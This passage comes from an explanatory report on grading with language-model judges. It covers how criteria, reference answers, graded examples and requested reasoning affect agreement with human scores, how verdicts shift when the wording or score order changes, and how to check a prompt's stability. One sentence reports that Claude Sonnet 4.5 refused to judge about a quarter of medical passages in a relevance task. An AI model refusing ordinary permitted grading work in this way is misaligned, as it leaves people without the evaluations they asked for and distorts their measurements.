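- They had a language model paraphrase the criteria, with the same meaning but different wording. After checking the results by hand, they had more than 2,400 new names and descriptions.
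- They removed some of the criteria from a record at random. Since the overall score depends on the criteria, they trained a small regression model to work it out from the scores for single criteria. On records it had not seen, it was off by only 0.12 points on average.
- They converted the five-point scores to other scales, such as pass or fail, three points and ten points, with simple rules.

Hu and colleagues then mixed the altered records into the training data. The average error fell from 0.699 to 0.684 points on Alignbench and from 0.703 to 0.676 on SynUI. The agreement score rose from 0.577 to 0.586 on Alignbench and from 0.569 to 0.581 on SynUI. These figures come from earlier versions of the test sets and don't match the ones in the table. They had expected the change to add a feature, not to improve the grades, and they think the variety kept the model from memorising its prompts.

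The gains are small. The human scores in both test sets are for Themis's standard criteria on a five-point scale, so the figures show that training on varied prompts did no harm to ordinary grading and may have helped it. They don't show how well Themis applies other criteria or scales, so a customer who writes new criteria for a ten-point scale still has to check the grades against human ones.

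## Which additions to a grading prompt bring grades closer to human ones

A grading prompt can include criteria, score descriptions, graded examples, a reference answer, background on the task, or a request that the judge explain its reasoning. Researchers usually measure an addition's effect with an ablation, which removes one part from a full prompt to see how much worse the grades get. The result depends on what remains in the prompt, because two parts may give the judge the same information.

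### Criteria and reference answers

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran an ablation on BIGGEN-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that include instruction following, reasoning and tool use. Each question comes with a reference answer and its own hand-written criteria, with a description of every score from 1 to 5. The judges, GPT-4o and Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B, graded each answer five times, and the table shows how closely their average scores correlated with human ones.

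| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Removing the criteria lowered GPT-4o's agreement with human grades by 0.075, and removing the reference answer lowered it by 0.028. Removing both lowered it by 0.179, much more than the sum of the two, so each partly makes up for the absence of the other. Adding either one to a prompt that has neither helps a lot, and then adding the other helps less. Llama's agreement fell more than GPT-4o's in all three cases.

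GPT-4o's consistency hardly changed. Krippendorff's alpha across the five runs was 0.908 with the full prompt and 0.896 with neither part. Repeated runs alone would therefore not have shown that anything was wrong with the bare prompt.

### How much a criterion needs to say

When Yamauchi and colleagues kept only the descriptions of scores 1 and 5 in these criteria, the judges agreed with humans at least as closely as they did with all five descriptions. The judges could apparently infer what the middle scores meant.

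An older experiment found even less benefit from detail. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) gave judges increasing amounts of instruction on 34 criteria from eight datasets, which included news summaries, stories, conversations and reasoning problems. The shortest prompt asked for a score for overall quality. The next named a criterion, such as "logicality", without explaining it. The longest added a definition of the criterion and a description of each score, both from the human annotators' guidelines. None of the prompts included a reference answer.

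| Judge | Quality in general | Criterion named | Criterion and scores described |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

The figures are average correlations with human scores. Naming the criterion helped GPT-4 Turbo, but also describing it added almost nothing. The two smallest models gained the most from the descriptions, while Phi-3 did worse with them. All of these judges are now obsolete, so the table is mainly of historical interest.

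The effects behind these averages varied widely between criteria. On one set of stories, the correlation rose from 0.193 to 0.273 when the prompt named the criterion, and to 0.340 when it included the full description. The guidelines for those stories define logicality as how well the story obeys common sense, which may not be clear from the word alone. On a set of conversations, the three figures were 0.421, 0.426 and 0.426. For insightfulness, naming the criterion raised the correlation from 0.327 to 0.444, but adding the description lowered it to 0.339.

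For some properties of a text, the judges' scores matched human scores less closely than those from a method that uses no instructions. Murugadoss and colleagues also scored each text by its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the wording is under the model. For readability, perplexity had a correlation of 0.731 with human scores, compared with 0.341 for judges given the full description.

The two studies seem to disagree about the value of criteria because they tested different kinds. Most of the criteria in the older study are general properties such as fluency, which a strong model can already recognize fairly well. BIGGEN-Bench's criteria are specific to a particular question, and a judge can't infer such requirements from general knowledge, for example that a reply about headphones has to mention a 30-day limit.

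### Graded examples and background

Graded examples can show a judge how human raters distinguish a 3 from a 4. Huynh and colleagues tested such examples along with other changes, again with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B as judges. They used two tasks that already had human ratings.

The first task was grading school essays from three assignments, one persuasive and two about a text students had read. Human raters had given each essay an overall grade, and a separate project had collected human scores for four or five criteria per assignment, such as organisation and word choice. The second task was checking whether 250 model responses followed their instructions. Three experts had given each response an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about the individual requirements. Only the judges received edited rubrics, so the human scores stayed the same.

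For grading by criterion, Huynh and colleagues wrote three versions of the prompt. The first put all the criteria into a single call to the judge, and the second used a separate call for each. The third, the edited version, kept the separate calls and added three graded examples (strong, middling and weak) and some background. For the persuasive essays, the background stated that expert readers had picked sample essays to show a range of skill, and that an unfinished essay should get credit for what the student had written.

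These are the values of Kendall's tau between judge and human scores for the persuasive essays:

| Criterion | GPT-4o, separate calls | GPT-4o, edited | Llama, separate calls | Llama, edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideas | 0.474 | 0.552 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| Organisation | 0.497 | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.529 |
| Word choice | 0.452 | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.459 | 0.553 | 0.559 | 0.523 |
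| Conventions | 0.362 | 0.472 | 0.491 | 0.487 |

On the word choice criterion, the same edit raised GPT-4o's agreement with human grades by 0.102 and lowered Llama's by 0.040, both statistically significant changes. GPT-4o improved on all 13 criteria in the three assignments, by about 0.05 on average. Llama improved on five, got worse on seven and stayed the same on one, with an average change close to zero.

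GPT-4o started well behind Llama on the persuasive essays, and the edited prompt brought it roughly level. Perhaps the examples gave GPT-4o a standard that Llama was already close to, but the experiment can't confirm this. It also can't separate the effect of the examples from that of the background, because the edited prompt added both.

*Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) better isolates the effect of examples by comparing Llama 4's essay grades with and without three graded examples. On one essay set, removing the examples lowered agreement with human raters from 0.663 to 0.503 on quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. On another set, agreement was 0.508 without the examples and 0.561 with the examples but a generic rubric in place of the detailed one.

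Adding more sample essays to a prompt does not always bring grades closer to human ones. Huynh and colleagues cut the number of samples in the original prompts for an overall essay grade from between 10 and 18 to three. GPT-4o's agreement with human grades fell from 0.437 to 0.387 on the persuasive essays and from 0.695 to 0.687 on a second assignment, but rose from 0.629 to 0.644 on a third. Only the samples for the first two assignments came with explanations of their grades, so the explanations may matter more than the number of samples. The different result on the third assignment may also be due to its rubric, which was written for that task alone.

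Examples have to match what the judge is grading. The edited prompt made little difference compared with separate calls on the yes-or-no questions about instructions. GPT-4o went from 0.464 to 0.471 and Llama from 0.445 to 0.426. The examples for those questions were about other instructions, whereas the sample essays responded to the same assignment as the essay being graded. Three examples raised GPT-4o's agreement on the overall score from 0.536 to 0.585 and Llama's from 0.470 to 0.578, but neither gain was statistically significant.

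### An overall grade or separate criteria

Huynh and colleagues expected judges to agree with humans more when grading one criterion at a time, but the results were mixed. On the persuasive essays, GPT-4o's tau was 0.437 for the overall grade with all the samples, and between 0.388 and 0.464 for single criteria in one call. Llama agreed with humans more on the overall grade (0.576) than on any single criterion. On instruction following, both judges agreed with humans more when giving an overall score than when answering yes-or-no questions. These comparisons are rough, since the human ratings and the scales also differed.

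On instruction following, the judges agreed with the experts much more when they answered each question about a response in a separate call than when they answered all of them at once. GPT-4o's agreement was 0.464 with separate calls and 0.167 with a single call, and Llama's was 0.445 and 0.166. In a single call, the judges leaned heavily towards "yes". On the essays the effect was much smaller, and GPT-4o did significantly better with separate calls on six criteria but significantly worse on four.

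Agreement among the human raters made an even larger difference. Without any examples, GPT-4o's tau was 0.792 for responses that all three experts scored the same overall, 0.559 where only two agreed, and 0.220 where none did. Some of this gap probably arises because experts agree on the easy cases. Still, an organisation whose raters disagree may gain more from agreeing on a standard than from rewriting the judge's prompt.

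### Examples inside the criteria

An example can also be a few words in brackets that show what would satisfy a criterion, such as the name of a relevant study or policy. *ResearchRubrics* tested expert-written criteria for grading research reports, with and without such examples. When the judge could only mark a criterion as met or not met, the examples raised its agreement with human annotators by 1 to 3 points of macro F1, depending on which system had written the reports. When it could also choose "partially satisfied", the gain was 3 to 4 points. The gains are small but appear in all six comparisons.

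In the same experiment, a language model rewrote the criteria with extra qualifiers and examples. Agreement on met-or-not-met verdicts fell by 19 to 22 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56. The paper attributes the drop to shifts in the criteria's meaning and emphasis. If so, the judge may have applied the new criteria correctly, but they no longer described what the annotators had checked.

This result applies to one way of rewriting, but it suggests that having a model "improve" a rubric is risky unless someone compares the new grades with human ones. Agreement between AI judges can't replace that comparison. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric can make judges agree more with each other without bringing their grades closer to human ones.

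### Exams with official answers

The largest effect of any addition comes from Lin (2026), *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, which used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Two fairly cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, both wrote and graded the answers. With the full rubric, which contained the official answer and marking criteria wherever the exam boards had published them, differences between these six judges accounted for 0.2% of the variation in scores, and more expensive models gave much the same grades.

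Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions, and the marking criteria turned out to have contributed very little. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers and not from the judges, was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 when the judges had only the official answer. Scores rose by 0.016 of full marks, and the average gap between the most generous and the strictest judge widened from 0.122 to 0.145.

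Removing the official answer as well lowered the intraclass correlation to 0.628 and raised scores by 0.074 of full marks. The judges also had more trouble telling the six writers' answers apart. On questions that a judge could check only against the official answer, the spread between writers' scores shrank to about a third of its former size. A mathematics question and one civics question kept their full spread, probably because the judges could work out the answers themselves. Reasoning effort now mattered too, as GPT-5.6 Luna's grades differed from the full-rubric consensus by 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort.

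However, no human graded these answers. The judges sensibly gave blank sheets zero and official answers nearly full marks, but the experiment can't show whether a human examiner would have agreed with their grades for the answers in between.

Exams are also a poor test for open-ended work. An official answer to a chemistry question largely determines what earns marks, so criteria that repeat it are redundant, but a reference answer for a short story determines far less. Three of the 12 questions were free-form essays, for which the exam boards publish no official answers, so removing the criteria seems to have left the judges with only the question. This made no visible difference, but only because the six writers' essays had scored within 0.04 of each other even with the full rubric. Either the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell which were better.

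On BIGGEN-Bench, where the tasks are more varied, the criteria instead helped more than the reference answer did. Lin's result is best taken as evidence about questions with an answer key.

### Reference answers without an answer key

References can still help in open-ended work if the prompt explains how to use them. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 11 open models pick the better of two answers on five datasets covering conversation, summarisation and general instructions. GPT-4o wrote the references.

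| Prompt | Agreement with human choices |
| --- | --- |
| Existing prompt, no reference | 72.3% |
| Existing type of prompt, reference inserted | 74.0% |
| New prompt, no reference | 73.7% |
| New prompt, reference with instructions for using it | 79.1% |

The instructions told the judge to check facts against the reference and to assess how closely each answer matched the reference in quality. They also discouraged content that went beyond the reference, which could be unfair to a good answer that takes a different approach. Themis, the scenario-based judge, gained little from references in open scenarios on one of its two test sets, and its prompts may not have used the references in the best way.

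A reference helps most when its author is more capable than the judge. With the new prompt, Mistral-Nemo's accuracy rose from 63.7% to 73.2%, while Llama-3.1-70B's rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%. Ten of the 11 models improved, and Qwen-2.5-14B lost about one point. When GPT-4o judged with references it had written itself, its accuracy rose only from 86.8% to 87.6%.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that a weak judge given better references could agree with human annotators more than GPT-4o did when given machine-written references. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that writing its own reference makes a judge better at grading when the reference is right but worse when it is wrong.

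A judge may not grade by the reference answer it is given, even when that answer is correct. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped the reference answers to factual questions for ones that contradicted what the judges had learned in training, and the judges often failed to grade by them. The swaps were artificial, but the same problem could arise when a company's policy has changed since the judge was trained.

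### Requested reasoning

Many grading prompts ask the judge to explain its reasoning before it gives a score. On BIGGEN-Bench, Yamauchi and colleagues found that this made almost no difference when the prompt already contained criteria and a reference answer. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation with human scores of 0.666 with an explanation and 0.664 without one. When the prompt had neither criteria nor a reference answer, the explanation raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487. Lin similarly found that extra reasoning effort by the judge helped only when the official answer was removed.

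In the comparisons by Shi and colleagues, asking the judge for an explanation lowered average accuracy from 72.3% to 71.2%. An explanation may still help someone reviewing the grades, but it makes every grade slower and more expensive.

Yamauchi and colleagues recommend spending the money on repeated grades instead. When GPT-4o gave scores without explanations, a single run at the most predictable setting had a correlation of 0.636, and averaging five scores raised it to 0.664. That gain is about as large as the one from the reference answer, and it requires no change to the prompt.

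### When added detail pays

Additions have the best record when they tell the judge something it could not easily have worked out. Expert notes on each report, which helped the judges in *DEER*, fit this description as well. The evidence supports the following conditions:

- **A reference answer** is worth adding when a question has an answer key that the judge can't reliably reproduce. In open-ended work, it helps mainly when its author is more capable than the judge and the prompt explains how to use it.
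- **Criteria** help most when they concern the particular question, and more so when there is no reference answer. General properties such as fluency may need only a name, and descriptions of the highest and lowest scores may be enough.
- **Graded examples** helped GPT-4o and Llama 4 on school essays. They should come from the same task, and a user who changes the judge has to test them again, because Llama-3.1-70B gained nothing on average from a prompt that helped GPT-4o.
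- **Background context** has no separate result in its favour, since Huynh and colleagues added it together with examples.
- **Requested reasoning** is useful for accuracy mainly when the prompt contains little else to go on.

Nearly all the comparisons with human grades used English texts and judges from 2024 or 2025. Newer judges can probably infer more on their own, which would make general advice less useful, but they still can't infer case-specific facts such as a shop's returns policy.

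## Whether the verdict survives a change of wording

A judge should give an answer the same verdict under two prompts that mean the same thing. If the shop's judge passes a reply when told to check whether it is "accurate" but fails it when told to check whether it is "factually correct", the verdict depends partly on the phrasing. One can test for this without human grades by running both prompts on the same answers and counting how often the verdicts match.

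A mismatch doesn't prove that the wording caused it, though. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a judge can change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same. Some rewrites also change the standard. If the shop extends its returns period from 30 to 60 days, a reply that promises 60 days should go from a fail to a pass, and a judge that keeps its old verdict is wrong.

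### Separating wording from chance

Running each prompt at least twice separates the effect of wording from that of chance. Suppose a judge passes a certain reply with probability p under one wording and q under another. The chance that two runs agree is then

- with different wordings: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)
- with the same wording, averaged over the two: ½[p² + (1 − p)²] + ½[q² + (1 − q)²]

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves −(p − q)². Rewording therefore costs no agreement if both wordings have the same pass rate, and it costs more the further the rates are apart. Here are some invented examples:

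| Pass rates with the two wordings | Agreement, same wording | Agreement, different wordings | Loss from rewording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% and 90% | 82% | 82% | 0 points |
| 90% and 70% | 70% | 66% | 4 points |
| 60% and 40% | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| 100% and 0% | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

In the first row, the verdicts differ 18% of the time, entirely by chance. With pass rates of 60% and 40%, the usual verdict changes from pass to fail, but agreement falls by only 4 points because the judge was already close to guessing. A small drop in agreement is therefore reassuring only if the judge usually gives the same verdict when the same prompt is repeated.

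The calculation can't show whether the two prompts really mean the same. Someone has to read them and decide.

### Forty pairs of prompts and 25 judges

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) applied this design to 25 judges from eight developers, not including OpenAI. The 880 items come from existing datasets with human labels. Each task has five short instructions, which make ten pairs. One pair for checking facts is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." Each judge evaluated an item under both instructions of a pair, twice per instruction.

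A script checked that the two instructions in each pair call for the same set of answers, give "yes" the same meaning, use the vocabulary of their task, and are not near-duplicates. Neither people nor an independent model checked whether they call for the same judgment. Bellibatlu and colleagues had language models check this, and the models found every pair equivalent, but the team discarded the result because the models had looked at how the pairs were built. The 20 instructions are public, and the paired versions do look interchangeable. But the reading difficulty within a pair differs by up to 3.7 school grades, so some of the measured effect could come from one version being harder to follow.

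The table shows how many percentage points of agreement the judges lost when the instruction changed, compared with a repeat of the same instruction.

| Task | Verdict | Average loss | Range across judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 | 6.2 to 33.2 |
| Accuracy of a statement | Yes or no | 5.7 | 1.2 to 14.0 |
| Better of two chat answers | A or B | 4.5 | 0.0 to 13.1 |
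| More relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 | −0.8 to 11.4 |

Coherence is by far the least stable. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 99.8% of the summaries the same score when it saw the same instruction again, but only 79.2% when the instruction changed, for example from "Rate the coherence of this text" to "How coherent is the following text?" Much of this is due to the five-point scale, which gives the judge more scores to choose from. Most of the changed scores moved by only one point on the scale. After Bellibatlu and colleagues merged scores 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the average loss on coherence fell to 7.4 percentage points.

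The smallest loss that matters in practice had been set at 2 points. Judges from the same developer tend to behave alike, and after allowing for this, only the losses on coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded that threshold.

Larger models were not reliably more consistent when the wording changed. Among the 8, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen3, the largest lost the most agreement on relevance. The choice of judge still matters, since Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.2 points on coherence while Llama 3.1 8B lost 33.2.

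### Noise that looks like stability

On one of the two hosts tested, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored coherence too inconsistently for the test to show whether rewording affects it. It gave the same score only 63.0% of the time when the instruction was repeated and 62.8% when it was reworded, so the small loss of 0.2 points is not evidence that the judge is robust. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore excluded from their averages all 11 results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

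Self-agreement also depends on how the judge runs, so a published consistency figure is a poor guide to how the same model will behave in another set-up. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded in batches of fifty inside agent software, its agreement with itself on coherence dropped from 99.8% to 68.4%. Its loss from rewording shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points, even though the judge had become less dependable. Qwen3-8B was the most repeatable judge in the study by Norman and colleagues, which also used MT-Bench, but in *JudgeSense* it agreed with itself on only 82.7% of MT-Bench pairs. Part of the gap arises because *JudgeSense* counts unreadable outputs as disagreement, and 11% of Qwen3-8B's outputs there were unreadable.

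Unreadable output can also look like a change of verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost an unusually large 15.8 points on relevance, but 32.7% of its outputs on one side of the comparison were unreadable, against 12.2% on the other, possibly because some instructions don't require a one-letter reply. It also refused to judge about a quarter of the passages, which were medical, while Haiku refused none.

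### Reversed answer labels

The first version of *JudgeSense*, released in April 2026, had a more serious problem. One of its instructions asked whether a response contained factual errors, so "no" meant the response was accurate, whereas "yes" meant it was accurate in the other instructions. The software compared only the words, so a judge that answered both kinds of question correctly appeared to contradict itself.

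The error was discovered because the apparent rate of changed verdicts was nearly the same for every judge. Real sensitivity to wording varies between models, so a uniform rate suggests a fault in the test. Bellibatlu and colleagues have withdrawn that version and its figures, including their estimate of how much instability the reversed labels had caused. None of the instructions in the current version reverse the labels, so the error does not affect the results above.

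The same mistake is easy to make when rewriting a prompt by hand. A shop that changes "Does the reply follow our policy?" to "Does the reply break our policy?" has to swap "yes" and "no" in one set of results before comparing the two.

### Five changed verdicts out of twenty

Taking the majority verdict over repeated runs removes much of the noise, so a change in that verdict is better evidence that wording matters than a change between two single runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose between two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same question. The order of the answers varied between runs, so this figure may include position bias as well as chance. At the most predictable setting, the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

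For ten of the questions, Yagubyan also wrote a second prompt and ran each prompt 20 times with each judge. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 question-judge pairs, 2 for GPT-4o-mini and 3 for GPT-4.1-mini.

Five changes in 20 cases give only a rough estimate of how often the second prompt changes a verdict. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 49%. Even this range is probably too narrow, because it treats the 20 cases as independent, although both judges saw the same ten questions.

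Some of the five changes could be due to chance, since the experiment did not compare two sets of 20 runs with the same prompt. Yagubyan also found that the majority of 20 runs matches the majority of all 50 about 97% of the time. As a rough estimate, two separate sets of 20 would then disagree in about 6% of cases, so chance alone is unlikely to explain all five changes. But the second prompt also gave the judge step-by-step instructions, so the two prompts differed in more than wording.

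Running the same prompt 50 times shows precisely which verdict the judge reaches most often with that wording, but another wording may produce a different majority.

### Steadier scores that separate answers no better

If small edits can change a score, more detailed instructions might hold it in place. Choi and colleagues tested this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions from the same set of results. In their study the graded texts take the place of the pupils, and different versions of a grading prompt take the place of the questions. The model for a text of quality θ is

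P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β))),

where α is how sharply a version of the prompt separates better texts from worse ones, and β is the quality a text needs for a score of at least k. Each version has its own α and its own β for every score, but θ is the same for all of them.

Choi and colleagues used four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with five synonyms. They calculated two figures for each judge and criterion. The first measures how steady the judge is across versions by comparing how much the quality of texts with the same score varies under each one. A value of 0 means that this spread is the same under every version, and they accept anything up to 0.10. The second, marginal reliability, is the share of variation in estimated quality that reflects differences between texts rather than uncertainty in the estimate.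 They accept 0.70 or more.

They then replaced short instructions for grading conversations with detailed ones. These are the averages over five criteria for six of their seven judges:

| Prompt | Variation between versions | Marginal reliability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short instructions | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Detailed instructions | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Detailed instructions and requested reasoning | 0.15 | 0.73 |

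The detailed instructions made the judges more consistent but hardly improved their ability to tell texts apart. Switching from a three-point to a five-point scale helped more with this. Marginal reliability also doesn't measure agreement with people.

Although detailed instructions made scores steadier on average, they made them less steady in seven of the 30 combinations of judge and criterion behind the table. For the seventh judge, GPT-4o-mini, adding a request for reasoning to the detailed instructions raised the variation from 0.15 to 0.33. The finding also covers only trivial edits. It suggests that a detailed prompt will give similar scores despite a typing error, but not that two people writing detailed prompts for the same purpose would get the same scores.

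### The order and names of the scores

Layout can matter as much as wording. Li, Dou and colleagues, who are not the team behind Auto-J, wrote *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) after noticing a problem while grading a financial advice assistant. When they added one example of an answer worth 4 points, the scores of unrelated answers shifted.

In their experiments, they kept the text of the score descriptions but listed them from 5 to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. The table shows the share of scores that changed on BIGGEN-Bench. For comparison, the last column shows the effect of adding a reference answer with full marks.

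| Judge | 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference answer added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% | 37.6% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% | 36.5% |

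For Qwen3-8B, reversing the list changed more scores than adding a reference answer did. The study used the most predictable setting but did not repeat the original prompt, so an unknown part of each figure is due to chance. *JudgeSense* found that even at this setting, some judges change more than a quarter of their coherence scores when the same prompt is repeated.

With the reversed list, Qwen3-8B's correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.509 to 0.522, so the changed scores were not necessarily worse. Most of the changes were one point, but a shop that blocks every reply scoring below 4 would still block different replies.

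Li and colleagues recommend trying unconventional layouts, such as a list from 5 to 1, because some of them raised agreement with human scores. The evidence for a general rule is thin, since the reversed list helped all five judges on BIGGEN-Bench but only three of the five on FLASK, the other dataset with human scores. The paper also advises against random order, yet GPT-4o had its highest correlation on BIGGEN-Bench with that layout.

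### Effects that depend on the judge

A prompt change that helps one judge may do nothing for another, even when the change is substantive. In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026) had three models each grade 153 psychology essays from three British universities with 27 prompts. The prompts combined three levels of detail in the criteria, three levels of information about how marks are usually distributed, and three ways of arriving at a mark. These prompts differ in content, so a good judge may grade differently under them.

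For Gemini 3 Flash, the level of detail in the criteria explained 57% of the differences in error between the 27 prompts, while the other two factors had no significant effect. For GPT-5.4, only the method of arriving at a mark mattered, explaining 35%. For Claude Opus 4.6, that method explained 32% and the information about marks explained 24%. These percentages are imprecise because there were only 27 prompts per model, and the one for GPT-5.4 could be anywhere from 8% to 60%.

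The best prompt also differed between universities. Gemini did best with the full criteria at one and with no criteria at another. At the first, its typical error was 5.84 marks out of 100, compared with 6.95 for giving every essay the average mark. The worst result there was 10.94, from Claude with the barest prompt. Corsi and colleagues attribute such gaps to the prompt, but this one also includes the difference between Gemini and Claude. Picking the best and worst results from the same essays they report on also exaggerates the gap.

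*AgentJudgeBench* found a similar dependence in a different field. Its judges check whether an AI agent has called the right software tools with the right inputs and in the right order, and a program supplies the correct scores. With Qwen3-32B as the judge and Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, a structured prompt that described each criterion separately raised agreement with the program by 4.8 to 6.5 points compared with a free-form prompt. With QwQ-32B judging the much smaller SmolLM3-3B, the structured prompt raised agreement by 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones, but lowered it by 0.8 points on hard ones. Both the judge and the agent differed between the two tests, so it is unclear which of them caused the difference in results.

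Another test in the benchmark shows that the effect of a wording change can depend on the work being graded. The original prompt had judges give full marks by default when they had no correct answer to consult. Changing the default to half marks raised average agreement on hard tasks by at most 1.0 point for the three strongest agents, but by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest, whose mistakes had passed under the old default. A shop that replaced its support assistant but kept the judge could likewise find that the prompt's wording matters more or less than before.

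### Effects that depend on the answer

Instability tends to be concentrated in particular items. In Yagubyan's experiment, GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict in all 50 runs on ten of the 29 questions, but on eight others more than a fifth of its verdicts went against the majority.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, use this to estimate which verdicts of a panel of judges are likely to be wrong. Each judge compares two answers under the original conditions and, on some datasets, under changed ones, such as swapped answers or a stricter rubric. A statistical model then splits the judge's confidence in an answer into several parts:

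log-odds = a × q + b + d + k + random error

Here q is how strongly the panel as a whole prefers the answer, a is how strongly this judge responds to that preference, and b is the judge's general leaning. The effect of the changed conditions has two parts, d for the whole panel and k for this judge in particular.

The effects add up on the log-odds scale, so the same change matters most in close cases. A shift of 1 on that scale moves a judge from 50% to 73% confidence, but from 95% to only 98%. This pattern is an assumption of the model, not a finding of the study, but it fits the common experience that borderline answers are the ones that flip.

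Ba and colleagues combine sensitivity to changed conditions with two measures of the panel's uncertainty into a risk score that needs no human labels. On pairs from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, the panel's majority verdict was wrong in 34.3% of all cases and in 19.5% of the half with the lowest risk scores. On LLMBar, the figures were 37.1% and 23.8%. Selecting the safer half with a simpler measure of uncertainty gave error rates of 22.2% and 26.5%, so the added benefit is modest, and these results don't show how much of it comes from the changed conditions. A shop could apply the idea by sending replies with unstable verdicts to a person.

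### A stability check for each tailored prompt

Someone who writes a prompt for a new scenario picks one of many equally good wordings. The grades partly depend on that choice, but a single set of grades doesn't show how much. The effect also varies with the judge, the task and the answers, so the results above don't allow a general estimate, and each tailored prompt needs its own check.

A shop could write three versions of its prompt that the support team regards as equivalent and run each twice on the same 200 replies, which takes 1,200 gradings. Suppose runs with the same version agree on 97% of the replies and runs with different versions agree on 90%. The change of wording then accounts for 7 percentage points of disagreement. Reading the replies whose verdict changes may reveal a vague criterion. If most of them tell the customer to wait for an email, the team has to decide whether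 such a customer "knows what to do next" and write the decision into the prompt. The new text will change the standard slightly, so the team should check the grades against human ones again.

The sample has to be fairly large. If a rewording changes 5 of 100 verdicts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. *JudgeSense* used 130 to 250 items per task, and 36 of its 87 usable results were still too imprecise to detect an effect of the size they showed. The check should also use the same software and settings the judge will have in use, as the example of Claude Haiku 4.5 in agent software shows.

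More tailored grading prompts need more checks. A unified prompt needs one, while Themis's ten scenarios would need ten, because rewording a scenario's criteria may change the verdict even if rewording the shared template doesn't. With separate criteria for each of 10,000 questions, an organisation can only check a sample and hope the results hold for the rest.

Comparisons between prompts have the same weakness, because most studies test each kind of prompt in a single wording. On BIGGEN-Bench, Yamauchi and colleagues found that adding a reference answer to the criteria raised GPT-4o's correlation with human scores by 0.028. Li and colleagues got the same gain for GPT-4o on the same benchmark by putting the score descriptions in random order. The two studies used different prompts, so the match is partly a coincidence, and other evidence supports reference answers. But a gain of 0.02 or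 0.03 from one tailored prompt is too small to credit to the tailoring until it also appears with other wordings of both prompts being compared.

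## How prompts and rating scales change a judge's strictness

A lenient judge and a strict one can rank answers identically, like two examiners who give the same marks but set the pass mark at 50 and 60. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, to language models. The theory distinguishes a judge's sensitivity, which is how clearly it separates good answers from bad ones, from its criterion, which is the threshold an answer has to clear and is higher for a strict judge.

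Suppose the evidence in favour of an answer, as the judge perceives it, averages 0 for bad answers and 2 for good ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A judge with threshold t passes a share Φ(2 − t) of the good answers and Φ(−t) of the bad ones, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For 100 good and 100 bad answers, this gives:

| Threshold | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | Pass rate | Accuracy |
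| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 93 | 31 | 62% | 81% |
| 1.0 | 84 | 16 | 50% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 69 | 7 | 38% | 81% |

The judges with thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5 are equally accurate and rank the answers identically, but their pass rates differ by 24 points.

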